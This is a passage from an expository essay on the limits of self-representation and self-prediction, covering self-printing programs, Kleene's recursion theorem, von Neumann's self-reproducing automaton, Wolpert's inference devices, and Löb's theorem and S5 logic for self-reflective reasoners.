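A finite agent can still have coarser self-knowledge. It can contain a summary of its present state, or a complete record of an earlier state if its memory has grown since. Royce likewise allowed that an ordinary map, on which one stroke stands for many details, need not show itself. But if a finite agent's bits can all vary independently, no part of it can always give a complete account of its full running state. The regress argument's conclusion is true of such an agent if perfect self-knowledge requires such an account.

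### Endless maps on a finite line

Infinite wholes are different. Take a straight road 100 km long and lay a map of it along the road itself, at a scale of 1:10, starting at kilometre 20. The place at kilometre x then appears on the map at kilometre

m(x) = 20 + x/10.

The map runs from kilometre 20 to 30 of the road. That stretch appears on the map from kilometre 22 to 23, and the maps inside it continue as follows.

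| Map | Starts at km | Ends at km | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 10 km |
| 2 | 22 | 23 | 1 km |
| 3 | 22.2 | 22.3 | 100 m |
| 4 | 22.22 | 22.23 | 10 m |

Exactly one point lies on every map in the series, the point that coincides with its own image. For this point, x = 20 + x/10, so 9x/10 = 20 and x = 200/9, or about 22.2 km. A fixed point of a rule is a point that the rule leaves in place. Royce mentioned that his maps of England would cluster around a limiting point whose exact position one could determine.

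The endless series of maps takes up only 10 km of road, and no two places share an image. Suppose every point of the road has a colour, which the map must reproduce. The colours outside the map then determine every colour on it except that of the fixed point. For example, kilometre 22.5 depicts kilometre 25, which is also on the map and depicts kilometre 50, which is outside it. So the colour at 22.5 is the colour at 50. Each step multiplies the distance from the fixed point by ten, so from any other point on the map we eventually reach a place outside it. The fixed point depicts only itself, so it can have any colour.

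A line with infinitely many points can thus contain an endless series of exact maps, so logic alone does not support premise 5. A road made of atoms cannot contain such a series, because the fifteenth map would be a ten-billionth of a metre long, roughly the width of an atom.

Aristotle and many later philosophers argued that nothing real could be infinite in this way, and Royce sets out their arguments in a later part of the *Supplementary Essay*. One argument concerns an infinitely long rod that cannot stretch. If someone pulls the near end one foot closer, the argument goes, the furthest portion must also move one foot closer, so the rod has a furthest portion and was never infinite. But an infinite rod has no furthest portion, and every point on it can move by a foot without opening a gap. Royce's general reply was that the whole is greater than the part only in finite collections, and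 that such arguments assume the same of infinite ones.

Whether an infinite agent could represent itself completely depends on which facts about itself it has to represent. An infinite whole can be matched point for point with a part of itself, so each point can have its own image in that part. But by Cantor's theorem there are more sets of points than points, so not every set can have a point of its own to represent it.

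### A program that prints itself

A finite agent can also avoid the regress if it has to represent only its construction, not its momentary state. Premise 3 requires the representation to have a separate part for each part of the thing it represents. Texts do not need this, because a short text can specify a much longer one. For example, the 21-character instruction "write a million zeros" specifies a text of a million characters.

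The following program has two lines and prints exactly those two lines:

```
text = "print 'text = ', quote(text); print text"
print 'text = ', quote(text); print text
```

Each `print` command writes the items after it side by side and then starts a new line. The function `quote` puts double quotation marks around a text.

1. The first line stores a piece of text under the name `text`. This stored text is identical to the second line of the program.
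2. The first command of the second line prints `text = ` and then the stored text in quotation marks. The result is the first line of the program.
3. The last command prints the stored text without quotation marks. The result is the second line of the program.

The stored text describes only the second line. If it also had to contain the first line, it would have to contain itself, and the regress would begin. The program avoids this by constructing the first line from the stored text when needed.

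A program can also do other things with its own text. This one puts the whole text together under the name `me` and then measures it:

```
text = "me = 'text = ' + quote(text) + newline + text; print length(me)"
me = 'text = ' + quote(text) + newline + text; print length(me)
```

It prints 136, the number of characters in the program, including the line break. Any other calculation that uses `me` could replace `print length(me)`.

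A program can also contain an interpreter for its own language, so it need not leave out the machine that carries out commands such as `print`. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) construct a program that simulates its own source code on a virtual machine inside itself. They propose that an AI system needs this kind of ability to keep improving itself without outside help, and they find no evidence that current language models have it in full.

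A more serious limitation is that the text of a program is not its running state. While the second program runs, its memory holds `text`, `me` and a record of which command comes next, but `me` contains only the program's text. If a program takes no input, its text determines every later step, so the text and the number of steps taken so far give a complete, though compressed, description of its present state. This does not conflict with the counting argument, because such a program passes through only one series of states. A program that receives input can be in many different states after the same number of steps, and its text does not determine which.

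### Kleene's recursion theorem

The American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that any program can use its own text in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Recursive Functions*, he proved the theorem with little explanation in a paper about notations for infinite ordinals. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) points out that he had in essence constructed a self-reproducing program long before the first computer. Computer scientists have rediscovered the method many times since.

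To state the theorem, we number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each program takes a number as input and either outputs a number and stops or runs forever. Two programs are equivalent if, on every input, they either give the same output or both run forever.

**Theorem.** Let f be a computable rule that assigns a program number f(x) to every number x. Then some program n is equivalent to program f(n).

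The rule f can be any systematic way of altering programs, and the theorem implies that every such rule leaves the behaviour of at least one program unchanged. This holds even for rules that seem to change every program. Suppose f(x) is a program that runs program x and adds 1 to its output. If x runs forever on every input, it has no output to add 1 to, so f(x) also runs forever on every input and is equivalent to x.

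The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives the following proof in symbols.

1. For each number x, let b(x) be the number of this program: "On input y, run program x on input x. If it stops with output z, run program z on input y." To calculate b(x), one only has to write this program out with x filled in. So b is computable and has a value for every x, even if program x runs forever on input x.
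2. The rule that takes x to f(b(x)) is also computable. Let k be the number of a program that computes it.
3. Let n = b(k).
4. By the definition of b, program n on input y first runs program k on input k. Program k stops with output f(b(k)), which is f(n). Program n then runs program f(n) on input y. It is therefore equivalent to program f(n).

The key step applies program k to its own number, just as the diagonal lemma applied a formula to its own number. The encyclopedia quotes the logician Robert Soare, who describes the proof as "a diagonal argument that fails". In Cantor's argument, the altered diagonal is never a row of the table. Here the entries are the functions that programs compute, and f alters them. The altered diagonal is computable, so it is one of the rows. Where that row crosses the diagonal, the original and altered entries are the same, so f leaves this function unchanged.

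For self-description, a second form of the theorem is more useful. For any program F with two inputs, there is a program n that does on input y whatever F does on inputs n and y. To prove this, let f(x) be the number of a program that has x built in and, on input y, runs F on x and y. The first form of the theorem gives a program n that is equivalent to program f(n), which runs F on n and y. If F outputs its first input, program n outputs its own number. If F adds its two inputs, program n adds its own number to its input. A programmer may therefore include the instruction "let x be the number of this program" in any program, and some program will carry it out.

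### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another machine as complex as itself. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, whereas organisms have offspring as complex as they are. As Zhang and colleagues recount, he imagined an almost unlimited supply of elementary parts floating in a large container, and automata that collect and assemble them.

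A version of the regress argument seems to show that a machine could never build a copy of itself. It would need a complete plan of itself, and since the plan would be part of the machine, it would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on. *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) mentions similar arguments from the last century that no physical system can copy itself without destroying itself.

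Von Neumann's design has three working components, which an interview on Web of Stories describes, and a tape of instructions:

- A is a constructor. It builds any machine whose description it reads on a tape.
- B is a copier. It makes a copy of any tape, whatever the tape describes.
- C is a control, which sets A and B to work in turn.

The tape carries a description of A, B and C, and nothing else. C first starts A, which reads the tape and builds a new A, B and C. C then starts B, which copies the tape. Finally, C inserts the copy into the new machine and releases the machine. The new machine has all three components and the tape, so it is an exact copy of the original and can also reproduce.

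The tape contains no description of itself and needs none, because B copies the tape without interpreting it. The automaton therefore uses one description twice, once as instructions for A to follow and once as data for B to copy. The self-printing program also uses its stored text twice, once as its second line and once as the quoted data in its first line. *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem* calls the two techniques exactly the same. Wolpert, who uses Kleene's theorem to argue that a universe could simulate itself, considers von Neumann's proof essentially identical to Kleene's earlier one. Living cells also use DNA in two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it before they divide.

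Premise 3 therefore does not hold for all descriptions. A finite machine can contain everything needed to produce a complete copy of itself, and a finite program can obtain its own full text, without an endless series of smaller copies.

### What a program cannot find out from its own text

Some questions about a program depend only on its text, such as how long it is or whether it contains the word "print". A program that has its own text can answer all of these. Working out what the program will do is harder.

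The recursion theorem gives a short proof of Turing's halting theorem, that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. Suppose there were a program H that always stops and gives the right answer. On inputs x and y, it outputs "stops" if program x stops on input y, and "runs forever" if it does not. By the recursion theorem, there is then a program D that does the following on any input y:

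```
me = the number of this program
if H(me, y) = "stops", repeat this line forever
if H(me, y) = "runs forever", stop
```

If H outputs "stops" for D and y, then D runs forever. If H outputs "runs forever", then D stops. H is wrong in both cases, so there is no such program.

D has access to its own complete text, so the halting theorem does not result from a lack of self-description. In this proof, D can do the opposite of what H predicts only because it can give H its own number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the more usual proof, which reaches the same contradiction without the recursion theorem. That proof uses a program that stops on input x exactly when H outputs "runs forever" for program x on input x, and runs it on its own number.

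The halting theorem rules out a general method for deciding whether a program will stop, but it does not imply that a program can never establish whether it will itself stop. The program that prints 136 obviously stops, and one could add a command that makes it print "this program stops" as well.

For some programs, a given formal system cannot settle whether the program ever stops. Let S be a program that obtains its own text, lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic one after another, and stops if it finds the theorem "S never stops". If S stops, then Peano arithmetic proves that S never stops. But it also proves that S stops, because any finished computation can be verified step by step in Peano arithmetic, so Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Therefore, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, S runs forever, but Peano arithmetic does not prove this. The sentence "S never stops" behaves like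 the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the halting theorem to almost every question about what programs compute. Rice's theorem covers properties that depend only on which inputs a program stops on and what it outputs for them, such as stopping on every input or always outputting 0. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

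Yanofsky also derives this from the recursion theorem. Suppose some program could decide the property. Choose a program a that has it and a program b that lacks it. Let f(x) be b if program x has the property, and a if it does not. This rule is computable, so some program n is equivalent to program f(n). But program f(n) has the property exactly when program n lacks it, so they cannot be equivalent.

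Rice's theorem does not cover the property of printing one's own text, because a second program can print the first program's text, and so be equivalent to it, without printing its own. Fred Cohen proved separately that no program can detect every self-replicating program, which matters for computer viruses. *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem* summarises his argument. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that contains the detector, applies it to the program itself, and replicates only if the detector classifies the program as non-replicating.

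The halting theorem and Rice's theorem assume that programs can use unlimited memory. A machine with n bits of memory and no input has at most 2ⁿ states. If it has not stopped after 2ⁿ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same cycle forever. For a machine with 20 bits, that limit is 1,048,576 steps. An outside observer can therefore find out whether any such machine stops by counting its steps. But a counter that goes up to 2ⁿ needs more than n bits, so the machine doesn't have enough memory to run this check on itself.

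## A predictor inside the world it predicts

An outside observer can sometimes predict a machine that cannot predict itself. Whether the predictor is inside or outside also matters when predicting the whole universe. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knows all the forces of nature and the positions of all things at one moment, and can analyse all this information. For such an intellect, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain", and the future would be as plain as the past.

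Laplace assumed determinism, the view that the laws of nature and the state of the universe at one time allow only one state at each later time. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) separate two claims about prediction in such a universe. External predictability means that an observer outside the universe could predict everything in it. Embedded predictability means that some part of the universe, such as a person or a computer, could do so. They accept that determinism implies external predictability, but argue that embedded predictability fails even in a deterministic universe.

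### A device that does the opposite

The simplest argument for this uses a box with a red and a green light. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes the box, which flashes red if it receives the prediction that it will flash green, and green if it receives the prediction that it will flash red. Even a predictor with unlimited knowledge and computing power cannot correctly tell the box which light it will flash. If P is the prediction and A is the action, a correct prediction requires P = A, but the box ensures that A = not-P. The prediction would have to satisfy P = not-P, which has no solution.

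The box needs no free will, and any programmer could build one. Knowing more does not help the predictor. Suppose it prints "red" whenever it finds no solution. The box then flashes green, and the predictor can work this out in advance. But changing its answer to "green" would not help, because the box would then flash red. Speed does not help either if the prediction is due at a set time. Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* retells a version by the philosopher Richard Holton in which the predictor must either press a button or leave it alone at 11:59, and the light comes on at noon.

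The laws of nature determine both the wrong prediction and the flash without contradiction. Ismael adds that determinism does not guarantee an embedded predictor the information it needs. Only the total state of the universe determines the future. However many facts a predictor collects, some further object might still interfere, and no collection of particular facts includes the fact that nothing else exists. In special relativity the problem is worse, because no signal travels faster than light. Light from a lamp 200,000 km away takes about two-thirds of a second to arrive.

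### Popper and MacKay

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a calculating machine cannot fully predict its own future, even under classical physics. As Takács reports, Popper's predictor knows all the laws of physics, can carry out every relevant calculation, and is a physical part of the system it has to predict. Rummens and Cuypers find three arguments in his paper. In two of them, which resemble the regress argument, the machine cannot describe its own describing and cannot contain enough information about itself. These two arguments limit how much of its present state a machine can represent, but a machine can predict some of its actions without representing its whole state. For example, a program can print "I will print 7 at midnight" at noon and then print 7 at midnight.

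Popper's other argument uses Gödel's work. At noon the machine has to predict whether, at midnight, it will be able to answer a question about the consistency of the information it then holds. The machine cannot settle that question, so Popper inferred that it cannot predict whether it will have an answer. Rummens and Cuypers reply that the machine does not have to work on the mathematical question. A better machine could respond to all such questions with an error message and easily predict that it would.

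Popper's conclusion that classical physics is itself indeterministic does not follow, even if his arguments succeed. The box with two lights makes every prediction it receives false, yet the laws of nature and the state of the universe determine its behaviour.

Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, argued in a series of papers from 1960 onwards that no prediction of a person's choice is binding on that person, even if the brain is deterministic. Suppose a scientist examines Anna's brain and correctly works out that she will choose tea. An onlooker who knows this would be wrong to doubt the prediction. But if Anna learned of the prediction and believed it, her brain would no longer be in the state the scientist examined, and she might choose coffee.

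### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

A forecaster can sometimes avoid this problem by calculating how people will react to the forecast. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) quotes MacKay's claim that a prediction cannot account for the effect of someone learning it, and replies that control theory refutes this. Engineers routinely design controllers that allow for the effects of their own actions.

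Suppose that if a pollster publishes the forecast that x per cent of a town will vote, then 30 + 0.4x per cent vote. Publishing 30 brings out 42 per cent, and publishing 42 brings out 46.8 per cent, so both forecasts are wrong. A correct forecast has to satisfy

x = 30 + 0.4x.

So 0.6x = 30 and x = 50. If the pollster publishes a forecast of 50 per cent, 50 per cent vote. This forecast is a fixed point of the town's reaction, just as one point on Royce's map lies exactly at the place it represents.

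If turnout changes continuously with the forecast and stays between 0 and 100 per cent, there is a fixed point, a forecast that equals the turnout it produces. At a forecast of 0 the turnout cannot be lower than the forecast, and at a forecast of 100 it cannot be higher, so turnout and forecast must be equal somewhere in that range. The box with two lights has no fixed point because it has only two possible forecasts and swaps them. The box changes a prediction in the same way that the operation α changes each entry in Yanofsky's general diagonal argument.

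MacKay answered this reply by arguing that Anna makes no mistake if she rejects even a description of her brain that would be correct if she believed it. When she does not believe it, her brain is in a different state and the description is false. This argument concerns only what Anna has to accept, so the scientist may still predict correctly both whether she will believe the description and what she will choose. It also applies only to choices that depend on her beliefs. If she would choose tea whatever she thought of the forecast, she would be wrong to reject a forecast that she will choose tea.

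### Wolpert's inference devices

Wolpert replaced such examples with a general definition and proved theorems from it. Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe, each covering the whole of time. An inference device is a pair of functions on U:

- The setup function X gives the device's configuration in each history, including the question it has to answer.
- The conclusion function Y gives the device's answer in each history, which is either "yes" or "no". Each answer occurs in at least one history.

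The quantity in question, such as the colour of the sky at noon, is also a function on U. Call it Γ, and suppose it has at least two possible values. The device infers Γ if, for every value γ, there is a setup x such that in every history u with X(u) = x,

Y(u) = "yes" if and only if Γ(u) = γ.

In other words, for each question of the form "Is Γ equal to γ?", some setup guarantees a correct answer. The definition sets no time for the answer, so it covers observation and memory as well as prediction.

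Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives an example with only three possible histories:

| History | Setup X | Answer Y | Quantity Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | 1 |
| b | 2 | no | 1 |
| c | 1 | no | 2 |

In setup 1, which occurs in histories a and c, the device answers the question "Is Γ equal to 1?". It answers "yes" in a, where Γ is 1, and "no" in c, where Γ is 2. In setup 2, which occurs only in history b, it answers the question "Is Γ equal to 2?". It answers "no", and Γ is 1. All of these answers are correct, so the device infers Γ.

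This definition is very lenient. Under setup 2 the device always outputs "no", which is correct only because Γ is always 1 there. The leniency makes the impossibility theorems stronger, because a device that fails this test also fails any stricter one.

**No device infers every function.** Let Γ be Y, the device's own answer. To infer Y, the device needs a setup that guarantees a correct reply to "Is your answer 'no'?" But "yes" is wrong because the device's answer is then not "no", and "no" is wrong because its answer is then "no". No setup can guarantee a correct reply, so the device cannot infer Y.

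The same difficulty affects questions about the outside world. In a classical universe, each state leads to exactly one later state and comes from exactly one earlier state. Suppose Laplace's intellect is part of such a universe and gives its answers at 11 o'clock. Let V be the set of all noon states that follow from 11 o'clock states in which its answer is "yes". If someone asks the intellect "Will the universe be outside V at noon?", both answers are wrong, because the universe will be inside V if it answers "yes" and outside V if it answers "no".

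The proof uses no facts about chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of light. It applies to the universe with three histories and to infinite universes, deterministic or not. It resembles the halting theorem but also covers devices more powerful than any computer program, because it does not depend on how the device reaches its answer. The intellect fails even if its program already contains the correct answer. Adding a second intellect to handle the difficult question does not help, because the two, together with a rule for choosing a final answer, form a new device with its own answer.

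The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Scientific American, found it obvious that being part of the universe limits one's predictions about it, and doubted that Laplace would have disagreed. Wolpert also calls the proofs almost trivial, and finds their consequences for the theory of knowledge more interesting. The theorem refutes Laplace only if his intellect was meant to be part of the universe.

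### Devices that predict each other

A second device may be able to infer the answers of the first. Wolpert calls two devices distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other, so that nobody who sets up one restricts the choices for the other. **No two distinguishable devices infer each other.**

Wolpert illustrates this with a grid in which each cell has a purple particle and a yellow particle, each pointing up or down. The purple device's setup selects a row, and its answer is the direction of the purple particle, where "up" means yes. The yellow device's setup selects a column, and its answer is the direction of the yellow particle.

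To infer the yellow device's answer, the purple device needs one row in which the two particles always point the same way, so that its answer to "Does yellow point up?" is correct. It needs another row in which they always point in opposite ways, for "Does yellow point down?". To infer the purple device's answer, the yellow device needs one column of each kind. The two devices cannot both infer each other, because the row where the particles always agree would cross the column where they always disagree, and the particles cannot both agree and disagree in the cell where the row and column cross.

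It follows that in any group of devices, each distinguishable from every other, at most one infers all the rest, because two that did would infer each other. Wolpert proves that three such devices can still form a circle, in which the first infers the second, the second infers the third and the third infers the first, provided that some combination of their three setups never occurs. If all combinations of setups can occur, there are no circles of any length.

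These theorems concern guaranteed correctness, and the limits change considerably if high reliability is enough. Wolpert shows that two distinguishable devices can infer each other with accuracy arbitrarily close to perfect, because the troublesome combination of setups, though possible, can be extremely rare. The limit is stricter if each device has two setups and all four combinations are equally likely. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect accuracy, the product of the two devices' accuracies is then at most 1/4. For example, each device can reach 1/2 by answering one of two questions about the other device perfectly and guessing on the second.

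### States that an observer cannot tell apart

A different limit concerns the present. The physicist Thomas Breuer proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995) that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not the system is deterministic.

In the classical case, the reason is much the same as in the counting argument about finite agents. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that a measuring apparatus has fewer degrees of freedom, or independent ways of varying, than the larger system it belongs to. At least two states of the larger system therefore leave the apparatus in the same state.

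Unlike Wolpert's theorem, Breuer's theorem implies that an observer inside a system lacks ordinary information about that system. This is because Breuer's theorem does not depend on a question that refers to its own answer, and the states the observer cannot distinguish may differ in ordinary ways. It does not apply to an observer outside the system.

### A knower that gives no answer, or is outside the world

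The box with two lights defeats only a predictor that reveals its prediction. If the prediction stays secret, the box has nothing to reverse, and the prediction can be correct. A predictor can't avoid Wolpert's theorem as easily by keeping quiet, because in Wolpert's examples the answer is a state of a scientist's brain, which the scientist doesn't have to announce.

Yet the theorem does not identify a fact that the device cannot know. A device that cannot correctly answer "Is your answer 'no'?" is always right about "Is your answer 'yes'?", because either reply makes itself true. If it replies "yes" to the first question, the reply is wrong, but the device may correctly record elsewhere in its memory that it replied "yes". Similarly, a predictor that prints "red" may know that the box will flash green. If we treat the reply and the record as parts of a larger device with a new final answer,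 there is a new question that the larger device cannot answer correctly.

The theorem therefore counts against omniscience only if knowing something includes being able to answer every yes-or-no question about it. Wolpert accepts this condition because he wants to exclude cases such as a rock on the moon, whose temperature depends on whether it is in sunlight but which does not know that it is. Omniscience is usually defined as knowledge of every true proposition, which does not include the condition. An omniscient being could know that neither "yes" nor "no" would be a correct reply from it, and could decline to reply.

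Wolpert's proof requires that the device's answers be facts about the histories in U. It therefore does not apply to a being outside the universe if U contains only physical histories and the being's answers do not depend on them. This is external predictability, which Rummens and Cuypers accept. But an omniscient being also knows all truths about itself. If we enlarge U to include them, the being's answers are again among the facts in U, and the theorem applies to any being that has to answer "yes" or "no", even one outside space and time. An outside being's prediction also fails if the being tells it to the box, because the box will do the opposite.

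### The argument that there is at most one omniscient being

Ewert and Marks (2014), in *A Mono-Theism Theorem*, use Wolpert's work to argue that at most one being is omniscient over all others. They require an omniscient being to answer every question accurately, and explicitly exclude one that knows the answer but cannot communicate it. Suppose Alice and Bob are omniscient about each other, and someone asks them these questions at the same time:

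- To Alice: "Is Bob's next response 'no'?"
- To Bob: "Is Alice's next response 'yes'?"

If Alice says "yes", she is right only if Bob says "no", but then he is wrong about her. If she says "no", she is right only if Bob says "yes", and he is again wrong about her. Some other pairs of questions can both be answered correctly. For example, if each is asked whether the other will say "yes", both are right as long as they give the same answer. But Ewert and Marks hold that a single unanswerable pair is enough to show that Alice and Bob are not both omniscient.

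This conclusion depends on Wolpert's condition that the devices are distinguishable. He points out that devices that are not distinguishable can infer each other. If Alice and Bob could never face this pair of questions together, the argument would not rule out both being omniscient.

A more serious problem is that the same standard seems to rule out even one omniscient being, since nobody can correctly answer "Will you respond 'no' to this question?". Ewert and Marks reply that the omniscient being is outside time and has no future, so the question rests on a false assumption. But the question "Is 'no' your answer to this question?" doesn't mention the future. If a timeless being has to answer it, the being fails. If it does not have to answer such questions, then two timeless beings do not have to answer the questions about each other, and the argument no longer shows that there is at most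 one omniscient being.

Wolpert had also suggested, "somewhat tongue in cheek", that his results could be called a "monotheism theorem". They allow at most one device in a group of distinguishable devices to infer the answers of all the others. But that device cannot infer its own answer, so by Wolpert's standard no device is omniscient.

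## An agent that reasons about its own beliefs

If Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency. Reading "provable" as "believed by me" turns this result into the claim that an agent with consistent beliefs cannot believe that they are consistent. Whether the claim is true of an agent depends on how it reasons about its beliefs and on which sentences it can form.

### Smullyan's reasoners

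The logician Raymond Smullyan worked out this reading in a book of puzzles, *Forever Undecided*. His reasoners are idealised. They live for ever and sooner or later draw every conclusion that their rules allow. Let Bp mean that the reasoner believes p at some time. A reasoner of "type 4" meets four conditions:

- It believes every tautology, such as "p or not p", and if it believes both p and p → q, it believes q.
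- It believes that it draws such conclusions: for all p and q, it believes that if Bp and B(p → q), then Bq.
- If it believes p, it believes Bp.
- It believes that it notices its own beliefs in this way: for every p, it believes Bp → BBp.

The last three correspond to Löb's derivability conditions for PA. A reasoner of type 4 also knows that it is of type 4, so it has a correct description of its own rules and can prove about itself whatever we can prove by propositional logic about all such reasoners.

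Smullyan imagines a reasoner visiting an island where every native is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. The reasoner believes this, and a native tells it, "You will never believe that I am a knight." If k is the sentence "the native is a knight", the reasoner now believes k ↔ ¬Bk, so k is a Gödel sentence for its beliefs.

Suppose the reasoner also believes that it is and will remain consistent. It can then reason that if it ever believed k, it would believe what the native told it, ¬Bk. It would also notice its belief in k and so believe Bk, which would make it inconsistent. Since it believes it is consistent, it concludes that it will never believe k. But this is what the native said, so the reasoner concludes that the native is a knight. It now believes k, and therefore believes Bk. From Bk and k ↔ ¬Bk it infers ¬k, so its beliefs are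 inconsistent.

A visitor to the island can avoid this by giving up the belief that all natives are knights or knaves. PA cannot avoid it, because the equivalence follows from PA's own axioms by the diagonal lemma.

### Löb's theorem

In 1955 Martin Löb proved a more general result. For reasoners, it states that if a reflexive reasoner of type 4 believes Bp → p, then it believes p. Smullyan calls a reasoner reflexive if for every p there is a sentence k such that the reasoner believes k ↔ (Bk → p). The diagonal lemma supplies such sentences in PA. The proof of Löb's theorem takes nine steps.

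1. The reasoner believes Bp → p, by assumption.
2. It believes k ↔ (Bk → p), by the choice of k.
3. It believes Bk → B(Bk → p), because it knows that if it believed k, it would also believe what follows from k by step 2.
4. It believes Bk → BBk, because it is of type 4.
5. It believes Bk → Bp, because it knows that believing both Bk → p and Bk would lead it to believe p.
6. It believes Bk → p, by steps 5 and 1.
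7. It believes k, by steps 6 and 2.
8. It believes Bk, because it notices that it believes k.
9. It believes p, by steps 8 and 6.

In one of Smullyan's examples, a doctor tells a reasoner that a cure will work if the reasoner believes it will. The reasoner trusts the doctor but has no other evidence about the cure. If the reasoner is reflexive and of type 4, it will come to believe that the cure will work, so the cure will work if the doctor was right.

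*What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (2024) shows that Löb's theorem implies Gödel's second theorem. Let p be the falsehood 0 = 1. Then Bp → p is equivalent to ¬B(0 = 1), the statement that the reasoner is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if the reasoner believes that it is consistent, it also believes 0 = 1.

A consistent reasoner of this kind therefore cannot believe of every proposition that it is true if the reasoner believes it. It can believe this only of propositions that it already believes. Smullyan calls such a reasoner modest, and calls a reasoner conceited if it believes this of every proposition. A conceited reasoner that is reflexive and of type 4 believes every proposition, including contradictions.

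A consistent reasoner of this kind also can never believe that there is something it does not believe. Suppose it believes that 7 is odd, and also that it will never believe that 7 is even. It knows that if it were inconsistent, it would believe everything, including that 7 is even. It would therefore infer that it is consistent, and would thereby become inconsistent. Such a reasoner recognises each of its beliefs as a belief but, unlike an omniscient being, can never identify anything it does not believe.

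These results limit what a reasoner can believe about its own accuracy, but they do not prevent it from being accurate. PA, for example, proves only truths but cannot prove that it does. A consistent reasoner also does not have to conclude that it is inconsistent. *Forever Undecided* takes its title from reasoners that can never decide whether they are consistent. These reasoners are consistent, reflexive and of type 4, and whenever they believe that they believe something, they do believe it. If such a reasoner believed that it was inconsistent, it would believe that it believed a contradiction. It would then believe the contradiction, and so be inconsistent.

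One could try to avoid Löb's theorem by weakening the rules for belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) looks for axioms from which the theorem does not follow, so that an agent can keep the principle that its beliefs are consistent. The paper rejects dropping that principle, because the logic would then describe how people with contradictory beliefs think instead of how they ought to reason.

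### Knowing what one knows and what one does not

Economists and computer scientists usually model knowledge with a logic called S5, in which self-knowledge is complete. Let Kp mean that the agent knows p. The agent knows every theorem of the logic, and the axioms are:

- K(p → q) → (Kp → Kq): the agent knows whatever follows from what it knows.
- Kp → p: whatever the agent knows is true (factivity).
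- Kp → KKp: if the agent knows p, it knows that it knows p (positive introspection).
- ¬Kp → K¬Kp: if the agent does not know p, it knows that it does not know p (negative introspection).

The agent knows Kp → p for every p, because this is an axiom. In Smullyan's terms, the agent is conceited. If Löb's theorem applied to it, it would know everything, including contradictions. Yet S5 is consistent, as one can show with a model introduced by the economist Robert Aumann.

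The model has a set of states, each of which Battigalli and Bonanno (1999) describe as a complete description of the world. An event is a set of states. The agent's information divides the states into separate cells, and the agent cannot tell apart states in the same cell. The agent knows an event E in a state if the whole cell containing that state lies inside E.

Suppose there are only two states, "rain" and "dry". If Ann has a window, each state is its own cell, and if she doesn't, the two states form a single cell.

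| | States with a window | States without a window |
|---|---|---|
| It is raining | rain | rain |
| Ann knows that it is raining | rain | none |
| Ann knows that she knows this | rain | none |
| Ann does not know that it is raining | dry | rain, dry |
| Ann knows that she does not know this | dry | rain, dry |

If Ann has a window, she knows every event that holds, including events about her own knowledge, so she is omniscient within this small model. If she has no window, she does not know whether it is raining, but she knows that she does not know.

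The single axiom Kp → KKp generates the whole series "Ann knows that she knows that she knows", and so on. Replacing p with Kp gives KKp → KKKp, and repeating this gives every further step. The series causes no problem here because the second and third rows of the table contain the same states, as would all later rows. Ann therefore needs no extra state or cell to know that she knows, whereas each of Royce's maps needed its own area of ground.

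Löb's theorem does not apply to S5 because K is an operator, which attaches to a sentence to form a new one, as "not" does. In PA, provability is a predicate of numbers, so the diagonal lemma applies to it. The language of S5 has no numbers or names for its own sentences, so none of its sentences can refer to themselves.

Aumann's models contain no event that could serve as a Gödel sentence either. Such an event would hold in exactly the states where Ann does not know it. The two-state model has four events. Without a window, Ann knows the event {rain, dry} in both states, so it would have to hold in neither, but it holds in both. She knows the other three events in neither state, so each would have to hold in both, but none does. With a window, Ann knows each event exactly where it holds, so such an event would have to hold exactly where it does not, which is impossible.

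The same is true of every such model. Suppose E holds exactly where the agent does not know it. By factivity, E holds wherever the agent knows it, so the agent knows E nowhere. E therefore holds in every state, so every cell lies inside E and the agent knows E everywhere, which is a contradiction.

Using an operator does not by itself prevent paradox. Richard Montague showed that a knowledge predicate in arithmetic leads to contradiction under natural principles, a result related to the paradox of the Knower. Many researchers then turned to operators. Perlis (1988), in *Languages with self-reference II*, replied that logics with operators are no safer from paradox once they allow as much self-reference as logics with predicates. S5 therefore shows that complete knowledge of one's own knowledge is not contradictory in itself, but it does not show that an agent could express such knowledge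 in a language as rich as PA's.

The S5 agent is also unrealistic because it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. In Wolpert's example, someone tells the agent the product of two huge primes. The product determines the primes, so the agent counts as knowing them even if no computer could find them.

*Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I* also uses KD45, a similar logic for beliefs, which need not be true. KD45 replaces factivity with the weaker axiom that the agent's beliefs are consistent. Suppose Ann considers only the dry state possible, whether it is raining or dry. When it is raining, she falsely believes that it is dry. She also believes that all her beliefs are true, since they are true in the only state she considers possible. An agent can therefore have complete insight into its own beliefs and still be wrong about the weather, and even about its own accuracy.

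### Players who model each other's beliefs

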